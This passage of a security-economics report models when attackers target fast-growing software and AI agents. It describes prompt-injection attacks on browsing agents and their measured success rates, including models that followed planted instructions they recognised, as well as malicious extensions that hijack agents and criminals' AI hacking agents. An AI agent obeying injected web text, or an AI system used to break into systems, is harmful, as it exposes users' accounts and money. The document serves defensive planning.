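| 10% | 500 | $10,000 | $9,000 profit |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a workable attack could be unprofitable if it reaches too few users. The attacker's profit depends on how many people let an agent read the page containing the attack while it has access to something valuable, which can be far fewer than the number who have installed an AI browser. A shortage of users can't be the whole explanation, though, because criminals reached OpenClaw users within about five days of its surge, when the agent was much less widely known than ChatGPT or Chrome.

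Low success rates also matter. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found by asking 13 models to summarise the pages. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so most often, in 8% of runs where they received the page as plain text. The overall rate for closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT, was 0.6%. In six runs, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

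However, most of those injections were crude, and summarising a page is simpler than browsing several sites. The 1.6% therefore shows how well existing injections work, while LayerX's success against all six tools is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. A criminal can also test the wording privately before using it. Keeping an injection working may be harder, since Perplexity changed Comet within two days of Brave's report. An attacker who needs months to recover the cost can't rely on an injection that may stop working in a week.

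The most convincing explanation is that criminals have easier ways to make money. A single stolen login is often hard to turn into money, as Herley argues, whereas a rented infostealer collects all the passwords on a computer at once. Attackers on ClawHub could already put text in front of an agent, yet most used this access to get malware installed, usually by the owner. If criminals with direct access to agents preferred to deceive people, they had even less reason to plant text on web pages and wait for an agent to visit.

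Poor detection may well be hiding small or targeted attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and it contains no private emails. A website can also show harmful text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Searching for known phrases misses text in other languages or with unusual wording, so the studies are most likely to miss the most skilled attackers. Victims might not realise that a web page caused their agent to act. Mass theft is probably not being hidden, though, because it would leave other traces, such as complaints to banks and payments into criminals' wallets.

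### What could close the gap suddenly

In the example above, the attack goes from a heavy loss to a large profit when the share of readers using an agent rises from 0.1% to 10%, even if the attackers' methods don't improve. The maker of a popular browser could cause such a rise by switching on its agent for all users.

Wider permissions could have a similar effect. Forcepoint, a security company that published ten live injections in April 2026, considers a browser assistant that can only summarise pages low-risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. An agent that can spend money without asking is much more valuable to a thief, because it removes the difficult step of turning access into money. If Zscaler's result held generally, and four in 26 agents that could pay did so, a $3 scam that cost $1,000 to set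 up would need about 2,200 visits from such agents to break even. If only one agent in 100 could pay without approval, the scam would need about 217,000 visits from agents of all kinds.

Google also expects attacks to grow because more capable agents are more valuable targets and because criminals are using AI to reduce their own costs. Once somebody finds profitable wording, others can copy it with little effort. Copying is already common, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Attackers could add the new wording within minutes to sites they already run, so attacks might rise almost immediately after agents' permissions change.

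### How long the defences took

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers access to a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model operate the browser. In Anthropic's tests, which used 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. For four types of attack specific to browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. A rate of 11.2% was still far too high for an agent with access to people's email, so Anthropic had good reason to start with a small pilot.

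In November 2025 Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, when the attacker adapted its methods. At the same time, it opened the browser extension to all Max subscribers, about three months after the pilot began. The two tests differed, so the fall from 11.2% in the earlier test to 1% does not measure progress precisely. Anthropic said 1% was still a meaningful risk. If agents opened a million pages with prompt injections as effective as those in the newer test, about 10,000 attacks would succeed.

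Google built its main protections against prompt injection before it released Chrome's agent features even to preview users. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026) date this work to the last quarter of 2025. A second model checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's request. This model doesn't see the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task and prompts the user for confirmation before purchases and other sensitive steps.

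Auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, followed in the first quarter of 2026. Google then adjusted the protections based on real use and built more sets of test attacks. It is hard to say how long the defences take to build because this work has no clear end, but users had the first protections from the day auto browse launched. Site Isolation, which Google had to add to an existing browser, took years.

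These protections mainly address what an agent reads on websites. In September 2026, researchers demonstrated an attack called BragJack, in which a malicious browser extension manipulates the agent (Ofonagoro, 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*). It affected agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude for Chrome. The attacker first has to get the user to install the extension, but criminals have been getting people to install malicious extensions since the early days of Firefox.

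## Forecasting when attackers arrive and when defences must start

Browsing agents have been on sale for more than a year, and criminals still make little use of prompt injection against them. By contrast, the first malicious add-on appeared in OpenClaw's store about five days after the agent became popular. A maker that could predict how soon attackers would arrive would know when to start building defences. Past cases suggest what this timing depends on, and a maker can use those factors in a short calculation to set a start date.

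### The cases side by side

| Product and start of surge | Attack | Attack delay | Defence | Defence build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac, no clear surge | Mass infection by Flashback | Not measurable | Gatekeeper | About 14 months after Mac Defender |
| Firefox, November 2004 | Data-stealing add-on | About 20 months | None dated | Unknown |
| Pokémon Go, 6 July 2016 | Counterfeit app | About 1 day | Android's block on unofficial apps | Already in place |
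| Zoom, March 2020 | Intrusion into meetings | A month at most | Passwords and waiting rooms by default | Two weeks or less |
| DeepSeek, 27 January 2025 | Counterfeit code packages | 2 days | Automatic scanning of new packages | Already in place |
| Claude Code, May 2025 | Nx malware that used installed agents | About 3 months | npm's block on installation scripts | Almost 11 months after Nx |
| Browsing agents, July 2025 (Comet's release) | Web pages that ask agents for money | Under 8 months | Chrome's check on each action | In place at launch |
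| OpenClaw, about 22 January 2026 | Malicious add-ons | About 5 days | Scanning of the store | About 5 days |

The figures for Gatekeeper and npm measure the time from an earlier attack to the release of the protection, because the dates of the decision and of wide adoption are unknown.

In the three fastest cases, people were already searching for the product, or for things to add to it, in places where an attacker could leave something for them to find. Players looked for Pokémon Go on unofficial download sites, programmers looked for DeepSeek's code in a public code library, and OpenClaw's owners browsed ClawHub. Zoom's intruders also had a ready route, because pupils posted the meeting links for them. The slower attackers had no ready route. Snifula's author sent out the fake Firefox add-on as spam, the Nx attackers had to break into a popular project, and someone who plants text on a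 web page has to wait for an agent to visit.

Reusing existing tools also saves time, but it distinguishes fast attacks from slow ones less well. The Pokémon Go counterfeiter used a remote-control tool that anyone could buy, and the ClawHub attackers used a rented infostealer. But Snifula was also adapted from existing spyware, and it still came 20 months after Firefox's surge. Attackers seem to reuse tools by default. In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci (2015) used records from more than a million computers and found that a single flaw accounted for most of the attacks on any given version of a program. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) notes that exploit kits in the preceding years drove millions of attacks with only three or four exploits each. An attack that needs a new exploit should therefore come later than one that only needs to rename existing malware.

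The value of each victim explains little of the delay before attackers arrive. Developers are among the most valuable victims, yet the first malware to use their coding agents took about three months to appear, while a counterfeit game aimed at ordinary phone owners took a day. Value probably has more effect on how much effort attackers make and how long they keep going.

Existing protections mainly affect how long new defences take to build. Zoom and ClawHub responded within two weeks because most of the work was already done, whereas Chrome's Site Isolation and Microsoft's overhaul of Windows XP took years.

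With eight cases and four possible explanations, almost any rule can be made to fit. The slowest case, Firefox, is also the oldest. Criminals in 2004 had fewer ready-made tools to rent, so Firefox's 20 months may be due more to the period than to the type of attack.

### The products missing from the table

The table can't show how often a surge in users leads to an attack, because people write case histories about products that attackers went after, and rarely about tools that grew quickly without trouble. In the earlier sections, the iPhone and Cisco's Webex come closest to being counterexamples, since they had huge numbers of users and drew comparatively few attacks of the kinds examined there. The larger studies have a similar gap. Clark and colleagues chose many of their programs from lists of the 25 most downloaded, purchased or favourite applications, so their median of 110 days to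 the first public flaw applies to successful software.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* argues that many attacks can never be profitable, which suggests that many tools surge in popularity without being attacked. Suppose 20 AI tools surge in a year. Attackers attack five of them, after ten days on average, and the other 15 go 90 days without an attack. A collection of case histories would include only the five, so a reader would wrongly conclude that every tool that surges is attacked, typically after about ten days.

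Statisticians handle this with a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens on a given day if it hasn't happened yet. *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation* (2016) applies the idea to hacked websites. The simplest estimate divides the number of first attacks by the total number of days for which all the products were under observation without one:

5 / (5 × 10 + 15 × 90) = 5 / 1,400 = 0.36% a day

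Assuming a constant attack rate, this gives an average delay of 280 days, compared with ten days for the attacked tools alone. The 280-day figure is itself unreliable because all five attacks came early, so the rate was evidently not constant. It is safer to say that one in four tools was attacked within 90 days.

Researchers also find attacks on famous products sooner, as with the fake Pokémon Go. This exaggerates how much sooner attackers come to those products. It doesn't cancel out the error from the missing products, which exaggerates how often attackers come.

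### Calculating the date

For a forecast, a maker needs the product's own numbers. Suppose it has N₀ users on day 0 and the number doubles every d days, so that on day t it has

N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Let a be the chance that one user falls victim, v the value of a victim to the attacker, and C the cost of preparing the attack. At the break-even point:

N₀ × 2^(t/d) × a × v = C

Solving for t gives the day from which the attack pays:

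t* = d × log₂(C / (N₀ × a × v))

The fraction is the number of times by which the user base must grow, and the logarithm converts this into a number of doublings. If the attacker then needs p days to prepare, and the defence takes b days to build, work on the defence must start by day

t* + p − b

Here is an example with invented numbers. A tool has 50,000 users, and that number doubles every 14 days. An attack would cost $20,000 to prepare, claim one user in a thousand as a victim, and earn the attacker $50 per victim. On day 0 it would bring in 50,000 × 0.001 × $50 = $2,500, an eighth of its cost. It would break even at 400,000 users, which the tool reaches after three doublings, on day 42. If the attacker needs no preparation time and the defence takes 90 days to build, work on the defence must start 48 days before day 0. The tool would have had fewer than 5,000 users then if it had been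 growing at the same rate.

| Change to the example | Attack pays from | A 90-day defence must start by |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 42 | Day −48 |
| Reused malware cuts the cost to $2,500 | Day 0 | Day −90 |
| Each victim is worth $100 | Day 28 | Day −62 |
| A safeguard halves the chance per user | Day 56 | Day −34 |
| Users double every 7 days | Day 21 | Day −69 |
| Users double once a year | Day 1,095 | Day 1,005 |

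Halving the chance that a user falls victim delays the point at which an attack becomes profitable by exactly one doubling time. That is 14 days for the tool in the example, but a year for a product whose user base doubles annually. To keep the attack unprofitable throughout the surge, the tool's maker would have to halve the chance again every 14 days, which no security team can do for long. Arce's model produces a milder version of this result, in which the market leader has to keep spending more on security to hold its share.

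The error that mistaken inputs cause in the forecast date is also proportional to the doubling time. If the true cost of the attack is a tenth of the estimate, the date is 3.3 doubling times earlier, which is about 46 days for the fast-growing tool and more than three years for the slow one. A forecast for a sudden surge can therefore be fairly precise even when the inputs are poor, though the date it gives may already have passed. Forecasts for slow products are less precise. The Mac's share of sales was growing at a rate that would have doubled it in about four and a half years, so it would have taken almost nine years to go from a threshold of 6% to one of 23%.

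It makes sense to run the calculation separately for each kind of attack, because C differs widely between them and N₀ for a counterfeit should include everyone looking for the product. This gives the maker several deadlines, and the defences that take longest to build aren't necessarily the ones to start first.

The attacker's preparation time is best set to zero, because attackers can see a surge as well as the maker can and can prepare while it is under way. They may launch before the break-even day, because an attack that stays up keeps reaching new users. In the example, a malicious add-on published on day 28 and still available on day 42 could have reached 400,000 users by then.

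### Where the formula is too early

Firefox is a useful check because its attackers were slow. With the invented values above, attacking it would have become profitable at 400,000 users. Firefox had 25 million downloads by March 2005, so it must have passed that level within months of its release. Adware aimed at Firefox had also appeared by that March, but the first malware that stole data from real victims came 16 months later.

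The likely reason is that Internet Explorer, with about 13 times as many users in the spring of 2005, was the better target. Replacing C in the formula with C + R accounts for this, where R is the profit from the best alternative target. If R is $60,000 in the example, the user base must reach 1.6 million and the date moves from day 42 to day 70.

A maker can't rely on those extra 28 days because, as on the Mac, the first attackers may lose little by leaving the rival product. The simpler formula is therefore better for planning, even though most attackers will come later.

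Growth can also stop. If the tool in the example levels off at 300,000 users, the attack never becomes profitable and the day 42 estimate no longer applies. OpenClaw's growth in GitHub stars slowed sharply within about three months of its surge. A maker should therefore compare the break-even point with the largest user base the product is likely to reach, as well as with its current growth rate.

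### Attackers who hold a flaw back

The formula assumes that attackers strike as soon as it pays. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, explain why some might wait. Their attacker has a way into a system and knows that using it may reveal it. They define two probabilities:

- Stealth (S) is the chance that the method still works in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that it still works in the next period if the attacker does not use it.

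The stakes, meaning what the attacker can gain, vary from one period to the next. The attacker chooses a threshold T and strikes only when the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that this happens in a given period, G the average gain when it does, and w the discount on future gains. The value V of the method is then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

V = qG / ((1 − wP) + qw(P − S))

In the main example, a roll of a die sets the stakes at 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. When persistence is 10%, the method is worth most (3.66) if the attacker uses it at once, whatever the stakes, because it will probably be useless by the next period. When persistence is 100%, it is worth most (7.69) if the attacker waits for stakes of at least 4. Greater stealth favours using the method sooner, because an attacker who is unlikely to be noticed loses little by striking today.

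Axelrod and Iliev conclude that criminals whose gains are steady, such as those who sell stolen card details, do best to strike at once and keep going. Their model doesn't include a growing user base, but it is easy to extend. If an attacker has a flaw that will work only once, waiting for the user base to double also doubles the number of possible victims, so waiting is better if the flaw is more than 50% likely to last that long. When users double every fortnight, nearly any unpublished flaw is likely enough to last. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws in Chrome and Firefox over three years. The attacker would therefore hold the flaw until growth slowed, then use it against the largest number of people.

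Attackers have no such reason to wait before releasing counterfeits and malicious add-ons. They can replace a fake site or add-on that is taken down, so they lose little by striking early. The formula is therefore most useful for these attacks. Attacks on unpublished flaws may come later and do more damage, so a quiet period after a surge is poor evidence that the product is safe.

None of the cases in the table clearly involves an attacker who waited for more users. The nearest parallel is in *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation*, which describes a few malicious sites running the publishing software WordPress 3.5.1 in early 2013 that looked like a small test. Nothing more happened for several weeks, and then a much larger campaign began. The study attributes such gaps to attackers working in batches, which is unrelated to user growth. Even so, if a maker finds one odd add-on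 and then sees nothing for a month, the attacker has not necessarily given up.

*Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes another reason for a late wave. Skilled hackers tend to keep an exploit to themselves while many sites are vulnerable, and sell or publish it when few are left. Less skilled attackers then use it against the remaining sites. A surge keeps adding new targets, so it may delay this stage.

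The model's weakness is that stealth and persistence are hard to measure. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* offers an alternative that they say needs fewer hard-to-measure quantities. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for flaws, each flaw is more likely to be discovered before whoever holds it uses it, so holders should use them sooner. The surge in flaws found with AI in 2026 therefore lowers persistence and gives attackers less reason to wait.

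### The case for waiting until the first attack

A maker that starts early may spend months on a defence against an attack that never comes. Böhme and Moore (2010) give the best argument for holding back. In their model, a defender faces 25 possible threats and has only a rough idea of which is cheapest for the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and carries out the cheapest undefended threat if it is profitable. In one version, the defender must choose every defence at the outset, while in the other it can add defences after seeing what the attacker does.

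| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if chosen once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (σ = 4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (σ = 8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can respond later builds three fewer defences at first than one who has only one chance to choose, and suffers two and a half times as many attacks. But the return on security spending is 52.8% rather than 31.2%, because less of the money goes on threats that don't materialise. With high uncertainty, the defender who has only one chance gives up defending altogether. A sensible policy can therefore let some attacks succeed.

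British banks had a similar experience when they introduced payment cards with chips and PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as they had expected, but they did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. Many banks then began to issue card readers for online payments, a defence they might have struggled to justify beforehand.

The model fits a fast-growing AI tool badly because it assumes that the defender can close a weakness by the next round. If a defence takes 90 days to build and work starts at the first attack, a tool whose user base doubles every 14 days will have 86 times as many users by the time the defence is ready. A tool whose user base doubles once a year will have only 19% more. Waiting for the first attack is reasonable when the defence takes less time to build than the user base takes to double, because the number of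 exposed users then less than doubles. It was therefore somewhat reasonable for Zoom and ClawHub to respond late, but it would not be for a maker who needed something like Site Isolation.

Böhme and Moore also acknowledge that they count only the defender's own losses. When malware empties a user's cryptocurrency wallet, the user bears most of the loss, so a policy that is efficient for the company can be bad overall.

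Their argument is strongest when the maker has no idea where an attack will come from, but makers can now predict more than they used to. After DeepSeek and OpenClaw, they can expect counterfeits and malicious add-ons in an unchecked store. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work before release, which it says can reduce the defender's uncertainty as well as raise the attacker's costs. A maker could reasonably build defences against predictable attacks in advance and keep some of the budget for whatever attackers try next.

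### How AI is changing the cost of an attack

An estimate of C from a year ago may already be far too high. Evidence from late 2026 indicates that costs are falling, but nobody has published a figure that could be used directly in the formula.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that attackers were combining software originally written for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resulting agents quickly try everything a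 target has connected to the internet.

Johnson also reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a flaw in the organisation's database software or the code around it. Loui said his company was tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents.

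This evidence concerns attacks on organisations' systems, not on the users of a new AI tool. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. Attackers gain speed, thoroughness and low running costs. C has therefore probably fallen most for attacks on known flaws that owners have not patched. It can't have fallen much for counterfeits, which were already cheap. The attacks are noisy, which makes them easier to detect, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be quieter.

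Attackers are still becoming more capable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC responded on 1 December by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

AI also affects the cost of the effort spent on each user, which the formula leaves out. If this cost is k, the attack earns a × v − k per user within reach, so it never makes money if k is larger than a × v. In the example, a × v is five cents, and ten seconds of human attention per user at $20 an hour would cost more than that. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that attacks that need effort for each user will reach only a tiny fraction of people.

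An AI system can supply that effort for much less. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that carries out a whole extortion attack, including a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files, for about $0.70 a run. That is still far too expensive to try on every user when each is worth five cents. But an attacker who runs it only on computers that are already infected pays $0.70 for a victim worth $50, and smaller open models would cost almost nothing.

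Each victim may also become worth more to attackers. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. The models found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of what they flagged was correct. A conventional search tool found just over 300, and less than 70% of what it flagged was correct. The models cost $60 to $100 and the conventional tool $1.50, but those were early 2025 prices. Infostealer operators who can have models read every stolen file this way should earn more from the same infection.

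Falling costs make most difference to slow-growing products. If C halves every h days, the break-even date becomes

t* = log₂(C / (N₀ × a × v)) / (1/d + 1/h)

where C is now the cost on day 0. Suppose that costs halve every six months, which is again an invented figure. The tool that doubles every 14 days then reaches break-even on about day 39 instead of day 42. A product that doubles once a year reaches it after one year instead of three. Makers of established products with modest growth have the most to lose from assuming that their break-even date is still far away.

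Johnson goes further and writes that attackers face no meaningful financial constraint in choosing targets, which seems too strong. If it were literally true, C would be zero and every product would be worth attacking from its first day, but criminals still have to turn access into money and avoid arrest, and AI has done less to make either easier. However, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. If so, C is falling faster than the defence build time.

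### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast of this kind is useful only if people can check it later, so the forecaster must write it down before the attack. The forecaster must also fix the list of products in advance, for example by including every AI tool on the day its use has doubled twice within a month. Tools that nobody attacks then still count towards the score.

For each tool and each kind of attack, the forecaster gives the probability that the first malicious item will appear within 7, 30, 90 and 365 days. An attack that uses a flaw could reasonably count once it meets CISA's test for exploitation, and a counterfeit or add-on can count once a sample is confirmed malicious. Items that a store blocks before anyone installs them should also count, because they show that attackers had arrived.

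The Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the attack comes and 0.49 if it doesn't. Five of the earlier 20 tools were attacked within 90 days. Giving every tool a 25% chance would produce an average score of 0.1875, while giving the five attacked tools 60% and the others 10% would produce 0.0475. The break-even formula is worth using only if it scores better than the flat 25% forecast, and with perhaps a few dozen surges a year, it could take several years to find out.

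It is fairer to measure the error in a predicted date in doubling times than in days, because an error in days makes forecasts for fast-growing tools look better than they are. In the example, where users double every 14 days, an attack due on day 42 that comes on day 14 is two doublings early. If the attacker struck at break-even, the estimate of C / (N₀ × a × v) was four times too high. User numbers and the rent for malware are fairly easy to check, so the error is usually in the chance per user or the value per victim.

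Scores should stay provisional for at least six months, since researchers may discover an early attack long after it happened. Forecasters also need to record which defences they expect. If a maker reads the forecast, adds checks to its store and is not attacked, the forecast may still have been right about the unprotected product. Comparing similar tools with and without such checks would help, though makers who expect attacks are more likely to add checks, which could skew the comparison.

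## What the delay implies for the pace of releases

A maker that expects attackers to arrive before its defences are ready can start work on those defences earlier or slow the growth of its user base, though commercial pressure works against both.

### Why makers ship first

The best-known explanation is Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, which blamed insecure software at least as much on incentives as on technology. Software is worth more to each user when others use it too. The first copy is expensive to make, later copies cost almost nothing, and switching to another product is expensive for customers. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a policy of "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" can be rational.

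Mandatory security controls also make work harder for the outside developers a new platform needs most, so the maker omits the controls and leaves users to deal with the consequences. Anderson was writing about Windows, but the description fits ClawHub well, since anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. Switching may be easier with AI agents, because an add-on is mostly plain text that another agent can often use. If so, being first matters less than Anderson's argument implies.

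Anderson also compared fraud at cash machines in different countries. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and fraud became widespread, while American banks spent less on security and had far less fraud. The maker of an AI agent is in much the same position as the British banks, because its users bear most of the losses.

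Ian Grigg went further and advised makers to delay security until growth sustains itself, a point Grigg calls "GP" in *GP2* (Financial Cryptography, 2005). Grigg argues that before GP nobody knows what the business will turn out to be, so a security design may be out of date within a month. Money spent on security is also unavailable for growth, and because growth compounds, early spending costs the most. In the worst cases, Grigg adds, elaborate defences had become too rigid to change, and criminals went around them. Grigg therefore recommends investing after GP but before fraud shows up on the balance sheet. This advice is hard to check because Grigg names none of the failed projects behind it.

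A sequel, Financial Cryptography's *GP3* (2005), lists signs that a product has reached GP. Outsiders build plug-ins for it, strangers trade with one another, third parties find uses the founders never planned, and fraud appears. Press coverage and awards don't count, because people can buy them. Fraud is good evidence because small frauds pay quickly or not at all, so a noticeable amount of it means somebody is making money.

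### When waiting fails

Grigg's plan needs a gap between the first signs of GP and serious fraud. Firefox's makers had many months, but OpenClaw's had almost no time because add-ons from outside developers and malicious add-ons multiplied in the same fortnight. Press coverage, which Grigg dismisses, would have been a useful warning for DeepSeek, since counterfeiters follow the headlines.

The plan also requires a quick response once fraud appears. Zoom responded quickly because its protections already existed, but a maker that has built none may need months.

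The balance sheet is also a poor warning sign when users bear the losses, because theft from users may affect it only later, through damage to the company's reputation. Grigg came close to conceding this in Financial Cryptography's *perception versus action, when should Apple act?* (2010), which describes Microsoft's security work as impressive by the mid-2000s but too late to repair the company's public image.

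### Six ways to gain time

| Option | What it buys | What it costs | Attacks it does little about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch | A day of building time per day of delay | Users who settle on a rival | Counterfeits, if people already know the name |
| Cap the number of users | Costly attacks stay unprofitable | Growth | Counterfeits |
| Open region by region | A trial on fewer people | Growth outside the first regions | Counterfeits |
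| Withhold the riskiest functions | Each victim is worth less | Usefulness | Infostealers that search the whole computer |
| Vet add-ons from the first day | Fewer malicious add-ons | Staff time and a smaller store | Attacks outside the store |
| Prepare protections and switch them on at a set number of users | Protection on time, with little inconvenience before then | Work that may prove unnecessary | Attacks nobody foresaw |

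In the forecasting example, the number of users doubles every 14 days, and an attack that costs $20,000 becomes profitable once the tool has 400,000 users.

At that rate of growth, delaying a launch lets rivals get far ahead. An equally attractive rival that launches 90 days earlier will have 86 times its starting number of users by the time the cautious maker launches.

The value of a delay depends heavily on how the maker uses it, because more testing before launch does little against a patient attacker. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, and so has a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't follow from the inputs.) Anderson's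 exceptions are changes that remove many flaws at once, or that make the security-critical part small enough to check thoroughly. A delay is most valuable when the maker uses it for a redesign, such as Chrome's Site Isolation, that would take years to add later.

A cap of 200,000 users would keep the $20,000 attack unprofitable while the cap lasted. It would not stop a $2,500 attack that reuses malware, because that attack becomes profitable at 50,000 users.

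A cap also creates a queue. Suppose 10,000 people a day decide they want a new agent. If each gets it within a day, about 10,000 people are looking for it at any time. If each has to wait 30 days, 300,000 people are waiting at any time. If one in ten of them keeps looking elsewhere, 30,000 people could come across a counterfeit, three times as many as without the cap.

**Opening by region** has the same drawback, as the fake Pokémon Go showed. OpenAI likewise limited access to GPT-5.6, opening it on 26 June 2026 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, news that the government had cleared a broad launch came on 8 July. For those 12 days, the public knew about a model that most people couldn't use. A maker can reduce the risk of fakes by announcing a product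 only when people can get it, and by running any queue on its one official site.

Withholding functions creates less scarcity, because users already have the genuine product. If an agent can't spend money or read email, a thief has less to gain. If this lowers the value of a victim from $50 to $5, an attack breaks even at 4 million users instead of 400,000, which the tool reaches about 46 days later. This delay ends when the maker adds the function. If the tool has 2 million users by then, the attack becomes profitable that same day. It is safer to open the function to a small group first, as Anthropic did with its browser pilot.

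**Vetting add-ons** takes the least work at the start. At ten minutes per add-on, one person could have reviewed the fewer than 50 a day that ClawHub received in mid-January 2026. Reviewing the 520 a day that arrived in early February would have taken about eleven people. Simple limits need no reviewers. If ClawHub had allowed each new account five add-ons a day, the account behind the largest wave could have published 15 in three days instead of hundreds. The attacker could have used more accounts, but would have needed to prepare them at least a week ahead.

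### Triggers tied to the number of users

Preparing protections early and switching them on later addresses much of Grigg's objection, because they don't burden users or developers while the product is small. This approach suits defences such as stricter defaults, limits on new publishers or a confirmation step before payments. The maker still has to retest them whenever the product changes.

The trigger must come before the break-even point, because a protection takes time to reach users. If that takes r days and the number of users doubles every d days:

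trigger = break-even point / 2^(r/d)

For a break-even point of 400,000 users, this gives:

| Days from trigger to protection | Trigger if users double every 14 days | Trigger if users double every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 362,000 users | About 328,000 users |
| 14 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 28 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 90 (not yet built) | About 4,600 | About 54 |

The last row shows why the maker has to build the protection in advance. Reaching 54 users would not prompt anyone to start a three-month security project.

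The number of users is a better trigger for protection than market share. Clive Robinson argued in a comment on Grigg's 2010 post that the size of the Mac's market, not its share, would determine when malware writers took an interest. A new kind of product may also have no settled market in which to measure a share. The maker should write down the threshold before the surge, when nobody is yet tempted to postpone protection for the sake of growth.

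### Why an open-source project cannot cap its users

A free and open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, so a project that closes its own download page can't stop people from sharing copies elsewhere, some of which may be malicious. The project also usually doesn't know how many users it has, so it needs a substitute measure, such as the number of add-ons submitted each day.

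The project can still control its own store, its default settings and the use of its name. OpenClaw's developers could have kept ClawHub closed to strangers until the scanner was ready, 11 days after the first malicious add-on appeared. Some people would have shared add-ons on other sites in the meantime, but attackers would not have had an official store to publish in.

### The case against slow release

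A maker learns little about criminals from a small pilot, because the pilot has too few users to be worth attacking. The maker learns what its own testers can do, and may build the wrong defences as a result. Grigg argues that the first frauds provide the only good data on which protections matter. This is a strong argument for opening a product to enough people to attract some attacks, provided the losses are small and the maker can respond quickly.

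Slow release can also send users to a less careful rival. Suppose one user in 1,000 falls victim if the maker launches at once, and one in 2,000 if it waits for its defences, while the rival's product claims one in 500. If a share s of users goes to the rival because of the delay, the two choices produce the same number of victims when

(1 − s)/2,000 + s/500 = 1/1,000

This gives s = 1/3. With these invented figures, the delay does more harm than good if it drives away more than a third of the users.

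RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries, warning that American limits on new models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in objecting, but its objection could still be right.

The feared attacks may never come. Criminals have barely used prompt injection against the users of browsing agents, for example, and nobody yet knows how much of that is due to the makers' caution.

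These objections are strongest against delays and caps, which keep people away from the product, and much weaker against vetting and prepared protections, which leave it open to everyone. A maker that can adopt only some of the six options should probably start with vetting and prepared protections.

### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting in products on the EU market, along with severe security incidents. The duty comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines:

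- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that even a serious flaw triggers the duty only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. The duty also covers products that were on sale before the rule began. Fines reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maker bears some of the cost of neglect.

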